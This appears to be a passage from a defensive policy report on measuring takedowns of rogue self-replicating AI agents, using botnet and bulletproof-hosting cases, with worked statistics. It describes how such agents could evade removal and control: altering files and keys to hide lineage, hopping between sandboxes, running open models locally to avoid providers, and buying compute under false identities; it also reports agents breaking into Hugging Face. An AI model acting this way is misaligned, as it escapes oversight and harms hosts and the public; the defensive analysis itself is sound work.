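Matching files can show that malware has reappeared only if the files stay the same. Ife and colleagues identified files by their hashes, short codes that change completely when a single byte of the file changes. Nearly all of Dorkbot's hashes changed every week, so defenders who matched hashes would have concluded that Dorkbot vanished each week and an unrelated worm replaced it. They would have measured a reappearance share close to zero for malware that was there all along. Ife and colleagues therefore tracked the three families by the names that antivirus companies gave to the files.

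An agent's text files would be even easier to change, since a language model can rewrite them in seconds without changing what they mean. Unrelated agents can also have matching files, because thousands of people can start agents from the same public framework and template. A match on those public files is therefore almost worthless as evidence. An agent's notes, logs and to-do lists are better evidence, because another agent would be unlikely to have the same ones by chance.

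Keys rarely match by chance, so a match is strong evidence of a connection, but the lack of one proves little. According to ESET's *What's up with Emotet* (2023), the botnet changed its cryptographic scheme after it reappeared. Black Lotus Labs adds that the old version used a single RSA key to encrypt and check its traffic, whereas the new one used a different kind of cryptography. A search for the old key would therefore have missed the new version. A shared login also doesn't show that one agent is a copy of another. In the British government test described earlier, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had registered.

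Tracing funds worked best in the invented example only because B, C and D took their money with them. An agent that returns with stolen credentials or runs on a free hosting tier leaves no payments to trace, and a wallet freeze that traps the old money also prevents further tracing. Payments can also create false links, as when a removed agent once paid another agent for a service but neither descends from the other.

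Analysts at cyber.wtf identified Emotet by its behaviour. The new program disguised its code in the same style as samples from 2020, and its messages still hid data in a cookie and used random web addresses. The encryption had changed, but the analysts concluded that the program "smells like Emotet, looks like Emotet, behaves like Emotet". They called their first findings preliminary and kept checking.

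That reasoning is stronger for malware whose code few people have than for agents built on public code. Two unrelated agents that use the same framework and model may well choose the same hosting company, the same way of earning money and similar wording. An agent can also change its behaviour just by switching to another model. Before using behaviour as evidence, defenders should test how often agents they know are unrelated behave alike. If one unrelated pair in 20 does, and investigators compare the agent on a new server with 100 removed agents, they should expect about five false matches.

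Defenders could reasonably call a link confirmed only if it has a private match, such as a wallet key, a traceable payment or a passage from the agent's own notes, and count links that rest only on behaviour or public files as possible. They would then report two shares. In the example, all four true returns have a private match and the false link to E does not, so the confirmed share would be 40% and the share including possible links would be 50%. Real cases would rarely be this clear. A careful agent that changed its files, keys and money would leave no confirmed link, and its return would look like the arrival of a new agent.

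### The Hugging Face incident

An agent can disappear from a machine because somebody removed it, because it planned to leave, or because the machine was temporary. The last two apparently happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the security of such tests, Siddik (2026) describes reports that the agents moved their control points (the places from which they receive instructions) from one public service to another and worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Siddik treats these claims as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the investigation and lack independent confirmation.

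If the reports are right, removal and reappearance are hard to tell apart in this case. Suppose an agent works for a day in 24 sandboxes, one after another, each set to close automatically after an hour. Investigators shut down the last one at the end of the day, and the agent never returns. Defenders have removed the agent once, with no reappearance, but a monitor that treats every closed sandbox as a removal would record 24 removals and 23 returns, a reappearance share of 96% with almost no delay.

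One remedy is to count a removal only when a defender causes it. As with abandoned servers, this requires the host's records. It also gives too much credit to a host that closes a sandbox a minute before it would have expired. The control points need a separate record, because closing one could interrupt many sandboxes, while closing a sandbox might interrupt only the agent inside it.

Another remedy is to treat all the sandboxes as one case and record a removal only after defenders have seen no activity from the lineage for, say, 24 hours. The 24 sandboxes would then count as one removal and no return.

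But requiring a quiet period before counting a site as removed can leave out the fastest returns. At least 13 of the 48 booters that the FBI seized in December 2022 were back within 19 hours. A 24-hour rule would count those 13 as never removed, leaving at most 35 removals and 12 returns. The reappearance share would fall from 52% to 34% or less.

A quiet period is unnecessary when a defender's action has a clear date, as with the booters. For an agent that keeps moving on its own, the share of time that its lineage is online is more informative than either reappearance figure. The agent in the example was online all day, although 23 of its sandboxes had closed.

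## The share of computing that comes through cooperative providers

An agent that returns after a removal has to get new computing from a provider. If that provider acts on reports, defenders can remove the agent again within days, but if it ignores them, the agent may stay up for months. A *cooperative provider* is a hosting, computing or model-access provider that investigates reports and removes confirmed rogue agents within a stated time, such as three days. The *cooperative share* is the share of rogue agents' computing that comes through cooperative providers.

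The share can't be calculated yet because no rogue agent has been publicly confirmed to be sustaining itself outside its developer's reach. The worked examples below use invented numbers, and the evidence about uncooperative hosts comes from human criminals' use of them.

### Why a falling share could warn early

Suppose that servers at cooperative hosts survive for one day on average after discovery, and servers elsewhere survive for 40. Within each group, a server is equally likely to go down at any moment however long it has been up, which makes the survival times exponential. If a share s of newly discovered servers is at cooperative hosts, then:

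mean takedown time = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 40

share still running after t days = s × e^(−t) + (1 − s) × e^(−t/40)

The last column of the table gives R, the number of successors per copy, for agents that make one new copy every 25 days, run undetected for ten days and have a 30% chance of being replaced after they are removed.

| Cooperative share of new servers | Mean takedown time (days) | Median (days) | Still running after 30 days | R |
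|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.9 | 0.8 | 5% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 1.0 | 9% | 1.05 |
| 70% | 12.7 | 1.2 | 14% | 1.21 |

When the share falls from 90% to 70%, the mean takedown time more than doubles, but the median rises by only about ten hours. Most servers are still at cooperative hosts, so half of all servers have been taken down before the slow hosts make much difference. A defender who watched only the median would see takedowns slow slightly while the population went from shrinking to growing. In this example, growth begins once the share drops below about 83%.

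The mean takedown time would be slow to reveal the problem. At uncooperative hosts, 47% of servers are still running 30 days after discovery, so nobody knows their takedown times yet. If defenders followed each server for 30 days and averaged only those removed by then, the mean would rise from 1.7 days to just 3.2. A survival curve would treat the unfinished cases correctly, but the later part of the curve would take months to complete. Defenders can usually identify the host on the day of discovery, because public registries list which company's network an internet address belongs to, so the share can change weeks before the mean does.

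A falling share can also be good news. Suppose that rogue agents run 90 servers at cooperative hosts and ten elsewhere. The cooperative hosts then learn to turn agents away at sign-up, and the number of servers that agents run there falls to 18. The cooperative share drops from 90% to 64%, although agents have lost 72 servers and gained none. Defenders therefore need to publish the amount of computing that agents have at cooperative hosts and elsewhere, along with the share.

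The share also depends on whether defenders count newly discovered servers or all discovered servers still running. If 90% of newly discovered servers are at cooperative hosts and new ones turn up at a steady rate, only about 18% of the discovered servers running at any moment are at cooperative hosts, because servers elsewhere last 40 times as long. After the fall to 70%, the cooperative share of running servers is about 6%. Counting new servers gives earlier warning because it reflects where agents are going now, but counting running servers comes closer to measuring the computing they use.

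### Servers, processor hours or model calls

In October 2026, police raided a data centre used by Virtualine, a hosting company that served criminals. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* reports that they seized dozens of physical servers, which ran hundreds of virtual ones, and obtained information about more than 3,000 customers. Virtualine would affect the cooperative share of computing very differently depending on whether defenders counted physical servers, virtual servers or customers.

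The choice of unit could matter even more for agents. Suppose 90 agents each rent a small server from a cooperative host and call a cooperative company's model 1,000 times a day. Ten other agents each rent a large machine from an uncooperative host and use it to run their own copy of a model, which answers 20,000 calls a day. Cooperative providers then supply 90% of the servers, 31% of the model calls and none of the AI processor hours that the agents rent directly.

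Server-days are a reasonable unit for hosting, with machines that carry AI processors counted separately. Tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) are a better unit for model access than calls, since one call can be a hundred times as long as another. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent produces upwards of five million tokens a day, at a cost of around $75. A small server costs far less, so a share based on servers alone could leave out most of an agent's spending.

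An agent that rents a server from one company and calls a model from another counts toward two shares, one for hosting and one for models. If an agent runs its own model, the company that supplies the machine counts as both host and model provider. But the two shares don't show how many agents defenders can reach. The table compares two groups of ten agents.

| Host | Model provider | Group A | Group B |
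|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 5 | 7 |
| Cooperative | Uncooperative | 2 | 0 |
| Uncooperative | Cooperative | 2 | 0 |
| Uncooperative | Uncooperative | 1 | 3 |
| **Cooperative share of hosting** | | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Cooperative share of models** | | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Agents with no cooperative provider** | | **10%** | **30%** |

An agent needs both a server and a model, so one cooperative company is enough to interrupt it. In group A, a report to the right company would interrupt nine of the ten agents. In group B it would interrupt only seven, although the share of computing from cooperative providers is the same in both groups. Defenders should therefore also publish the share of agents with no cooperative provider.

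Resale complicates the count because several companies may stand between an agent and the machine it uses. Canale and Soulis list the routes an agent can take to a model, including aggregators such as OpenRouter, which resells hundreds of models through one interface, and relays that pass on a provider's service under an unrelated web address. Most agent software lets the user switch routes by changing one setting.

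*Bulletproof* hosts are companies that knowingly rent infrastructure to criminals. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that they increasingly resell servers leased or stolen from legitimate companies, which may not know this is happening. The administrator of First VPN, a service popular with ransomware groups, used false identities to buy infrastructure from companies that might otherwise have refused him because of past complaints, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*.

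A report to such a reseller would probably achieve nothing, while the same report to the company that owns the machine might get the server removed within a day. Defenders can reasonably count a server as cooperative if they know of a company in the chain that has a record of removing such servers when asked. They should also record the reseller, since it may move its customers to another supplier.

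### Judging providers by what they do

Virtualine also shows why a stated policy is a poor test of whether a provider will cooperate. It told customers they could use its servers for any illegal activity except child sexual abuse material and terrorism. Starting in January 2026, police in three countries warned it about child sexual abuse material on one customer's forum, but it kept the forum online and helped the customer build a new site, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026).

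Many hosts that fail to act are probably ordinary companies. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study based on interviews with 24 participants, found that commercial hosts often refused to fix reported security flaws because their contracts made the flaws somebody else's responsibility. A report of a rogue agent is more serious than a report of outdated software, but a host could read its contract the same way if the agent paid its bills and harmed nobody.

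A well-known product doesn't guarantee quick removal either. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) is a 13-month study of PDF files that lure people to abusive websites. The files stayed up longest on object storage, a standard cloud service for keeping files, with an average of six months. Perhaps nobody reported them, so this doesn't prove that the storage companies ignored reports.

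Providers' own figures are hard to compare. Large social media platforms in the EU have to publish how long they take to act on content, but *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) found that their reporting practices differ too much for a thorough comparison. Outsiders can't check the underlying data, and platforms count the time only from when somebody notifies them.

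Researchers can measure responses from outside instead. *INFERMAL* (2025) did this for domain registrars, measuring the time from a malicious address's appearance on a blocklist until the domain stopped working or the responsible company put it on hold. For some domains, the researchers also notified the company, so they knew it had received a report. Defenders could test hosts the same way with reports of ordinary abuse, before any host receives a report about a rogue agent.

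A workable rule might class a host as cooperative if, over the previous six months, it removed at least 90% of confirmed cases within three days of a report. A host with few reports could meet this standard by chance. If a host removes only half of its cases in time, it still has a one in eight chance of removing three out of three in time. Hosts with few or no reports belong in a third group, "untested", rather than with those that ignore reports.

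The record used to class hosts as cooperative also has to come from an earlier period than the share itself. If defenders class hosts by this month's takedown times, a host that slows down this month becomes uncooperative and the share falls automatically. The share would then repeat what the takedown times already show instead of giving early warning.

### When a host is sanctioned or seized

The best-documented move between hosts in recent years involves Stark Industries, a network that Russian intelligence services often used for cyberattacks. The EU sanctioned it on 20 May 2025, but the move had begun before then and took months:

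- **10 April:** Stark began to shift its Russian infrastructure to another company, according to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead*.
- **8 May:** news media reported that sanctions were coming.
- **29 May:** nine days after the sanctions, a new brand called THE.Hosting appeared, as ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* recounts. A Dutch company, WorkTitans, operated it.
- **24 June:** the new brand got its own network number, which identifies a network to the rest of the internet.
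- **August to November:** the malicious traffic moved to the new network in what GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* calls a "seamless migration".

ELLIO, a security company that records attacks on decoy servers, found that the old network had gone offline, while the new one announced 485 blocks of addresses, including some it had inherited. A defender who counted only the servers on the sanctioned network would have seen the count fall to zero, but the cooperative share would probably not have changed, because the attacks moved from one host that tolerated them to another.

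In May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men who ran the new host and its internet supplier, MIRhosting, and seized more than 800 servers. One of the men, Andrey Nesterenko, told KrebsOnSecurity that the transfer was not meant to evade sanctions and that hardware and customers had moved before the sanctions took effect (*Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks*, 2026). MIRhosting says it had received no complaints or abuse reports about the attacks that a newspaper linked to its network. If that is true, it would count as untested on those attacks under the rule above, however many of them crossed its network.

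The Stark case is weaker evidence of what agents would do if hosts evicted them one at a time, because the operator moved the whole network and its customers did not have to choose a new host. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host, in 2025. ITPro's *A major ransomware hosting provider just got hit US with sanctions* quotes a security executive's prediction that the sanctions would be "only a temporary disruption", which does not show where Aeza's customers went.

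In March 2026, Virtualine began selling a protection plan that would move a customer's servers to another shell company after a police request. The FBI seized its main domain that October. Within hours, Virtualine published an open letter saying it could rebrand and carry on, perhaps within a day. Help Net Security also reports that the security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their network numbers in the previous 12 months. Government agencies warn that such a host can get a new number in two to five business days and move the same addresses to it.

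A few bulletproof hosts may matter much more than the rest. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that Virtualine received close to a fifth of the illicit money paid in 2026 to the bulletproof hosts it tracks, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). If rogue agents gathered at a few such hosts, closing one could remove a lot of their computing at once. The benefit would last only if the agents couldn't return when the host reopened under a new name.

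### Can defenders close computing to agents?

Whether defenders can raise the cooperative share depends on which other providers agents can use. Bollinger and colleagues see the few companies that serve frontier models as the most reliable structural point for detecting agents, and argue that an agent relying on such a model can't fully avoid those companies. They base this on a literature review and four expert interviews, so it is informed opinion rather than a tested result.

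The argument fails for agents that don't need a frontier model. If an agent runs an openly released model on its own machine, no model company sees its requests, and Bollinger and colleagues themselves describe the external traces as "close to zero". An agent could also run a weaker model itself and call a stronger one only for difficult tasks, so the company providing the stronger model would see only a few unremarkable requests.

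Closing one model account may not achieve much either. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw picks a model provider for each request, based partly on which are available.

How much the large model companies can do therefore depends mostly on how good a model an agent needs. The small models in Anthropic's experiments struggled to complete self-replication, which suggests that access to better models still matters, though it will probably matter less with each new generation of open models.

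An agent that runs its own model still needs processors, and people who study rogue AI disagree about whether anyone could stop it from getting them. Those who think restriction could work argue that it should be easier to stop an agent from buying computing than from stealing money, and that an operation with more copies of the agent is easier to notice.

The case against relying on cooperative providers is that there are too many sellers. Two rented machines with eight H100 processors each could hold a model with 500 billion parameters, and one would be enough if the agent compressed the weights to a byte per parameter. Some companies rent out such machines with hardly any identity check. An agent could also pay people to buy gaming graphics cards in shops, or set up a fake start-up to order hardware.

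Much of this disagreement is about whether the goal is to limit rogue agents or eliminate them. Controls could plausibly keep rogue agents from getting more than a small part of the world's computing, and the sceptics mostly accept that. Eliminating them is much harder, because an agent needs only one seller that doesn't check its customers. If controls worked only at the larger companies, rogue agents would have less computing in total, but more of what remained would come from uncooperative providers, as in the example where the cooperative providers' share dropped to 64%.

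#### Identity checks and decentralised markets

Most proposals for identity checks have targeted much larger customers than a rogue agent. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify who rents large amounts of advanced computing. It focused on powerful models that take enormous resources to train, and acknowledged that the scheme would miss less demanding models. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that computing companies watch for large deployments, which are noticeable because of the resources they use. An agent on one or two rented machines would probably be too small for either proposal to cover.

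Lower thresholds would catch more agents but also burden many more legitimate customers. The First VPN case shows another limit, which is that checks that accept false names mainly stop people without a false name to give. Checks would work better if companies shared what they knew about rejected customers, so that an agent couldn't try the same forged document at 20 hosts.

An agent can also look for sellers that take cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name two services that accept it for model access, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, and describe payment systems that let software pay without a person involved. A company that accepts cryptocurrency can still cooperate by closing an account when it gets a report. Decentralised markets, where many separate owners rent out their machines, may have nobody who can close an account across the whole network. These markets still seem small. Hyperbolic,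 which lets software rent processors with stablecoins, has claimed to have hundreds of H100s, while the largest cloud companies have far more.

Closing off open models would also hinder defenders, who can benefit, as a rogue agent would, from a model outside a provider's control. After a rogue agent broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff needed a model to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial models got in the way, so they used GLM 5.2, an open model, on their own machines, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes.

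### Estimating the computing that nobody sees

Defenders can calculate the share only from the computing they have found. They are likely to find the least at uncooperative providers, which will not search their own machines for agents or answer investigators' questions as a cooperative provider can. The observed cooperative share is therefore probably too high.

Capture-recapture, which Moore and Clayton used to count websites that recruited money launderers, can give a rough idea of what is missing. Suppose that one team lists 60 servers run by rogue agents, a second team lists 50, and 15 servers appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

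N = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

Together the lists contain 95 different servers, so the estimate implies that both teams missed another 105.

The estimate is too low if both lists come from the same kind of observer. For example, two teams that scan the internet for servers that answer would both miss every server that only makes outgoing connections.

Defenders could estimate this share more accurately by combining different kinds of evidence, such as internet scans and payment records. TRM Labs can see money going to a host even if the host's servers don't respond to scans. But a payment usually identifies a customer of the host rather than a particular server, so investigators would need further records to match payments to the servers found by scans.

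The estimate will be much too high if the two lists cover different places. For example, a list supplied by cooperative hosts and a list built from payments to bulletproof hosts would have hardly any servers in common. If lists of 60 and 50 servers shared only three, the formula would give 1,000. Failing to recognize the same server on both lists also inflates the estimate. When Stark's addresses moved to a new network, anyone who identified servers by network number would have counted the same server as two.

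#### Correcting the cooperative share

Defenders can also estimate each group of providers separately. The table divides the original lists of 60 and 50 between cooperative and uncooperative hosts.

| | First list | Second list | On both | Different servers seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative hosts | 48 | 40 | 14 | 74 | 137 |
| Uncooperative hosts | 12 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 120 |
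| **All hosts** | **60** | **50** | **15** | **95** | **257** |

Of the servers that the teams saw, 78% were at cooperative hosts. Estimating the two groups separately puts the cooperative share at 53%, because the small overlap between the teams' findings at uncooperative hosts suggests that they missed most of the servers there. It also raises the estimated total from 200 to 257. The combined estimate did not account for servers at cooperative hosts being much easier to find.

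However, the corrected share is fragile because the estimate of 120 depends on a single server that both teams happened to find. If 13 of the servers found by both teams had been at cooperative hosts and two at uncooperative ones, the estimates would be 148 and 60, and the cooperative share would be 71%. A difference of one server changes the share by 18 percentage points, almost as much as the fall from 90% to 70% that was enough to make the population grow.

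With lists this short, defenders would do better to publish a range than a single corrected figure. They could still watch the observed share for early warning, as long as the same observers kept using the same methods. If a new team started scanning bulletproof hosts, the observed share would fall even if no agent had moved.

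## Which measure best reveals a real change

A measure is most useful if it changes soon after the balance does and stays steady otherwise. None of the candidates does both. The table compares them with detection lag, which none of them includes. Its second column refers to the growth condition, R = b(U + T) + p.

| Measure | What it informs | How early it moves | What distorts it | Who holds the data |
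|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown time | T | The median within days, the mean after months | Changes in the mix of cases, abandoned servers, earlier discovery | Whoever reports the server, and its host |
| Reappearance share | p, mixed with copies made before the removal | After the follow-up period, often a month or more | Missed or false links between old and new servers | Investigators who keep the agent's files and keys, and companies that trace payments |
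| Reappearance time | Nothing in R, but it affects time online and the speed of growth | With the first returns, though slow returns come in last | Lineages that never return, slow detection of new servers | The same investigators |
| Cooperative share | Future values of T | On the day of discovery | Unseen servers at uncooperative hosts, changes in who is looking | Public network registries, plus each host's record of removals |
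| Detection lag | U | Late, because a copy has no recorded lag until someone finds it | Copies that nobody finds, missing start dates | Hosts and model providers |

Detection lag is probably the hardest of these to measure. Only a host or model provider is likely to know when an agent's server or account started, and even the host or provider may have deleted the records. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security company's investigations of break-ins during 2025, describes intruders who used a program called BRICKSTORM and went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days. A host with 90 days of logs should record such a case as "more than 90 days" and treat it as censored.

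Recorded lags are also too short when the population is growing, which is when defenders most need a warning. Suppose defenders find half of all copies after five days and the other half after 65 days, so the true mean is 35 days. If the number of new copies doubles every 60 days, the slow finds made this week started 60 days before the quick ones, when half as many copies were starting. This week's cases then include two quick finds for every slow one, so their mean lag is only 25 days.

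Takedown time has a different weakness in that it may have little effect on where abuse goes next. *INFERMAL* compared 1,066 combinations of domain registrar and domain ending, and found almost no relationship between how long phishing domains stayed up and how many there were. Sign-up rules mattered far more. Registrars that let customers open accounts or register domains automatically had about five times as many malicious domains, while those that checked a customer's phone number or email address first had 70% fewer. These are associations, and the study included only domains that came down within a month, so it can't show what happens at companies that never act. Still, agents may not start avoiding a host just because it speeds up its takedowns.

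The cooperative share can change because the hosting market has changed. If cooperative hosts shrink from 90% to 80% of all hosting, the share of rogue agents on them may fall by as much, even though agents choose hosts as before. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found a similar problem with counts by country, where the United States, Russia and Germany had some of the highest numbers of abuse cases but relatively low rates. It recommended that independent researchers continuously monitor abuse rates at hosting companies. For rogue agents, such researchers could publish the share of all hosting that is cooperative beside the share of agents on cooperative hosts.

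### Trends that mislead

According to Mandiant, the median time that intruders spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Yet the share of organisations that first detected the intrusion themselves also rose, from 43% to 52%. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the full report, Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, says the longer time probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication. The full report points to the number of espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, both of which had a median of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed, up from 8%.

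Both explanations could be partly right. If attackers of every kind now hide better, detection has become less effective, but it may not have if investigators only saw more of the kind that always hid well. Comparing espionage cases alone in the two years would help to show how much each explanation accounts for.

The same thing would happen if defenders started to report harder cases of rogue agents. In this invented example, hosts get faster at removing both kinds of case, and the average more than doubles:

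| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Mean takedown time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90, after 1 day each | 10, after 20 days each | 2.9 days |
| Second year | 60, after 0.8 days each | 40, after 15 days each | 6.5 days |

Defenders can correct for this by applying the first year's mix to the second year's times. With 90% easy cases and 10% hard ones, the second year's mean would be 2.2 days, which shows the improvement. They need to sort cases by difficulty at discovery, because after the takedown they will be tempted to call every slow case hard.

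Better detection can also raise the count without any real change, because it finds cases that were there all along. Suppose defenders find 40 servers one year and 90 the next, after installing a better scanner. If they keep the old scanner running and it finds 42, the comparable rise is from 40 to 42. Most of the other 48 may have been there in the first year but gone undetected. Improved tracking has the same effect on the reappearance share. If 60% of removed lineages return every year, investigators who spot half of the returns will report 30%, and those who spot 80% of them will report 48%. Running the old and new methods side by side for a few months is an inexpensive way to avoid mistaking better detection for a real increase.

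Hosts may also change how they work to make their figures look better. A host that wants a low median could have its staff close the easy reports first. Suppose it gets 80 easy reports and 20 hard ones a month, and it cuts the time for easy ones from two days to one while the time for hard ones rises from six days to 20. Its median halves, but its mean rises from 2.8 days to 4.8. Publishing the total number of days that reported servers stayed up would remove most of the incentive, since one server left up for 20 days would add as much to the total as 20 servers left up for a day each.

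Even that total can miss a host that removes servers but lets the same customer start new ones. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* found that abuse of hosting services lasted about nine months on average, longer than the individual files, because attackers kept uploading new ones. On 1,818 domains, the uploads continued for all 13 months of the study. An agent could likewise start a new server every day at a host that takes servers down within hours on average.

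When agents leave a server before the host removes them, the host looks quick at takedowns, so abandoned servers should be recorded separately. Researchers outside the host may be unable to do this. *Lifting The Grey Curtain* (2021), which tracked the servers behind fraudulent Android apps, counted a server as gone when it stopped responding. This is enough to estimate how long victims are exposed, but it can't show who ended the exposure.

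### When the hardiest agents remain

Takedowns change which agents are left. In the forum post *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax warns that evolutionary dynamics could make the threat from agents made of a few text files escalate quickly once it emerges. Copies differ slightly, and those hardest to remove leave the most successors, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones.

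This can make takedowns look less effective even when nothing about them has changed. If half of all lineages always return after a removal and the other half never do, the reappearance share will be 50% in the first round of removals. A second round can hit only the lineages that returned, so the share will rise to 100%. This may have happened to some extent with the DDoS-for-hire services, since nine of the 11 that police seized in the second wave had already survived the first. Defenders can avoid the false alarm by comparing only first removals with each other.

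Takedown time shifts in the same way. If 90 ordinary copies last two days after discovery and ten hardy ones last 30, the mean is 4.8 days. If takedowns then reduce the ordinary copies to 30 and the number of hardy ones stays at ten, the mean rises to nine days, even though there are 60 fewer copies and no host has become slower to act. The change that matters is a rise in the number of hardy copies, which neither the mean nor the total shows.

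It seems too strong to conclude from antibiotics, as some people do, that defenders should leave a type of agent alone unless they can remove every copy. In the growth condition, removing ordinary copies makes the hardy ones a larger share of the population but doesn't make them grow any faster. The advice would make sense if the two kinds competed for something scarce, such as free hosting or easily stolen credentials, because each removal would then leave more for the hardy agents. It would also make sense if agents learned from failed attempts to remove them. Nobody knows whether either is true of rogue agents, and leaving ordinary copies running would do immediate harm.

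### Reading the measures together

Many of these errors affect one measure and leave another alone, so changes in several at once are easier to interpret.

| What changes | Likely reading | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Median takedown time stays steady, more servers last over 30 days, and the cooperative share falls | Agents are moving to hosts that ignore reports | Count servers at each kind of host |
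| Takedown time rises, but detection lag falls by more | Defenders are finding the same servers earlier | Compare total time from start to removal |
| Fewer lineages return, but more unfamiliar ones appear | Agents are returning in disguise, or others are taking their place | Measure total activity, whoever is behind it |
| There are fewer lineages, but a larger share of removals end in a return | The easy lineages have gone and a hard core is left | Compare lineages at their first removal |

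The first pattern is the most worrying because each part of it is easy to dismiss, since the median looks fine and the tail takes months to show. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) studied abandoned cloud addresses that attackers had taken over. The owners fixed many of them within 15 days, but the number hijacked at any one time kept growing. More than a third of the hijacks lasted over 65 days, so a defender who stopped watching after a month would have missed much of the problem.

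Lumma Stealer, a program that criminals rent to steal passwords, shows how the move between hosts can happen. In May 2025, police and companies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that Lumma's infrastructure began to recover within weeks and that the number of targeted accounts was back to normal by July. Lumma had relied heavily on Cloudflare, a large American company, to hide its servers. After the takedown, it used Cloudflare much less and turned to other providers, including Russian data centres that its operators may have expected to be less responsive to police. Trend Micro gives no percentages and sees only attacks on its own customers, so this is evidence of the direction of the change but not its size.

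The DDoS-for-hire services seem to have moved in the same direction. Vu and colleagues found that the operators had registered 43 of the 49 domains seized in the first wave (88%) in the United States, but only nine of the 13 in the second (69%). American companies had helped suspend the domains, so American registration is a rough stand-in for cooperation. The numbers are small, though. A random 13 of these 62 domains would include at least four registered outside the United States about one time in eight.

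Lumma is also an example of the third pattern. Later in 2025, somebody published the identities of its alleged core members. Trend Micro reports that Lumma's activity then fell markedly and many of its customers moved to two rival products, Vidar and StealC, before Lumma picked up again in late October. Anyone who tracked only Lumma would have seen a success, even though victims might have been no better off. Ife and colleagues acknowledge that they also could not observe one criminal group replacing another in their study of malware takedowns.

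### How many removals a trend needs

Even a correct reading of a pattern can rest on too few cases. The log-rank test is the standard way to check whether two survival curves differ by more than chance would explain. With equal groups, the number of removals it needs across both periods is approximately:

D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

Here h is the new removal rate divided by the old one. The removal rate is the chance that a server still running will come down in the next day. The 1.96 allows a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed (a 5% two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power).

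D is about 65 if the removal rate halves and about 630 if it falls by 20%. D counts only removals, so if half the servers are still up when observation ends, defenders need about 130 cases to detect the halving and about 1,260 to detect the 20% fall.

A 20% fall in the removal rate can matter a lot. In the example where R was 0.9 and the population settled at 120 active copies, takedown time was two days. With that fall, takedown time rises to two and a half days, R rises to 0.925, and the population settles at about 167, nearly 40% more. Defenders would need hundreds of removals to show that takedowns had slowed.

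The formula also assumes that the removal rate changes by the same proportion however long a server has been up. That assumption fails when agents move to uncooperative hosts, because removal then slows mostly for the longest-lasting servers. In the earlier example, the cooperative share fell from 90% to 70% and the population began to grow. Defenders would need about 62 newly discovered servers in each period to detect that fall, by the standard formula for comparing two percentages with the same power and false-alarm rate as before. To detect the matching rise in the percentage of servers that last more than 30 days, from 5% to 14%, they would need about 150 in each period and would have to wait a month for the results.

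Frequent testing creates false alarms. A team that checks five measures every quarter runs 20 tests a year, so at a 5% significance level it should expect about one false alarm a year even if nothing changes.

#### Why one sweep counts for less

Removals that happen together provide less information about the removal rate than the same number of independent removals. Suppose a record holds 65 removals, but 45 of them were linked servers that one host deleted in a single sweep. Because the host made one decision, those 45 removals show little more about how fast hosts usually act than one removal would. The record therefore provides about as much information as 21 independent removals, which is enough to reliably detect a fall in the removal rate only if the fall is about 70% or more.

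When removals in a sweep are only partly linked, statisticians use a correction:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If servers are removed in sweeps of ten, and the correlation between removal times within a sweep is 0.5, each sweep counts for slightly less than two independent removals. The Lumma takedown was one operation against one criminal group, although it took down about 2,300 domains, more than three times the number needed to detect a 20% change if each domain counted separately. Defenders should record which operation each removal belonged to, so that analysts can count operations as well as servers.

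### Does the record of criminal takedowns apply to agents?

Almost all the real figures so far come from infrastructure that human criminals ran. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 and writes as MalwareTech, gives some reason to think the lessons also apply to rogue AI agents. In September 2026 he argued that autonomous attacks have been normal for decades. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988, and in 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Language models are much slower than ordinary code, and Hutchins calls attacks automated by AI "extremely rare".

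He was arguing against companies that sell AI-run defences, and he didn't discuss agents that nobody controls. He also conceded that "all bets are going to be off" for those products if criminals adopt sophisticated AI on a large scale.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argue that the botnet precedent doesn't hold for agents that adapt at each step. Every machine in a botnet behaves the same way, so one patch or one recognisable signature can stop them all. They expect the signatures of adaptive agents to be harder to find and to go out of date sooner. They also expect attackers to split their work among several model providers, so that no provider sees enough to recognise the attack.

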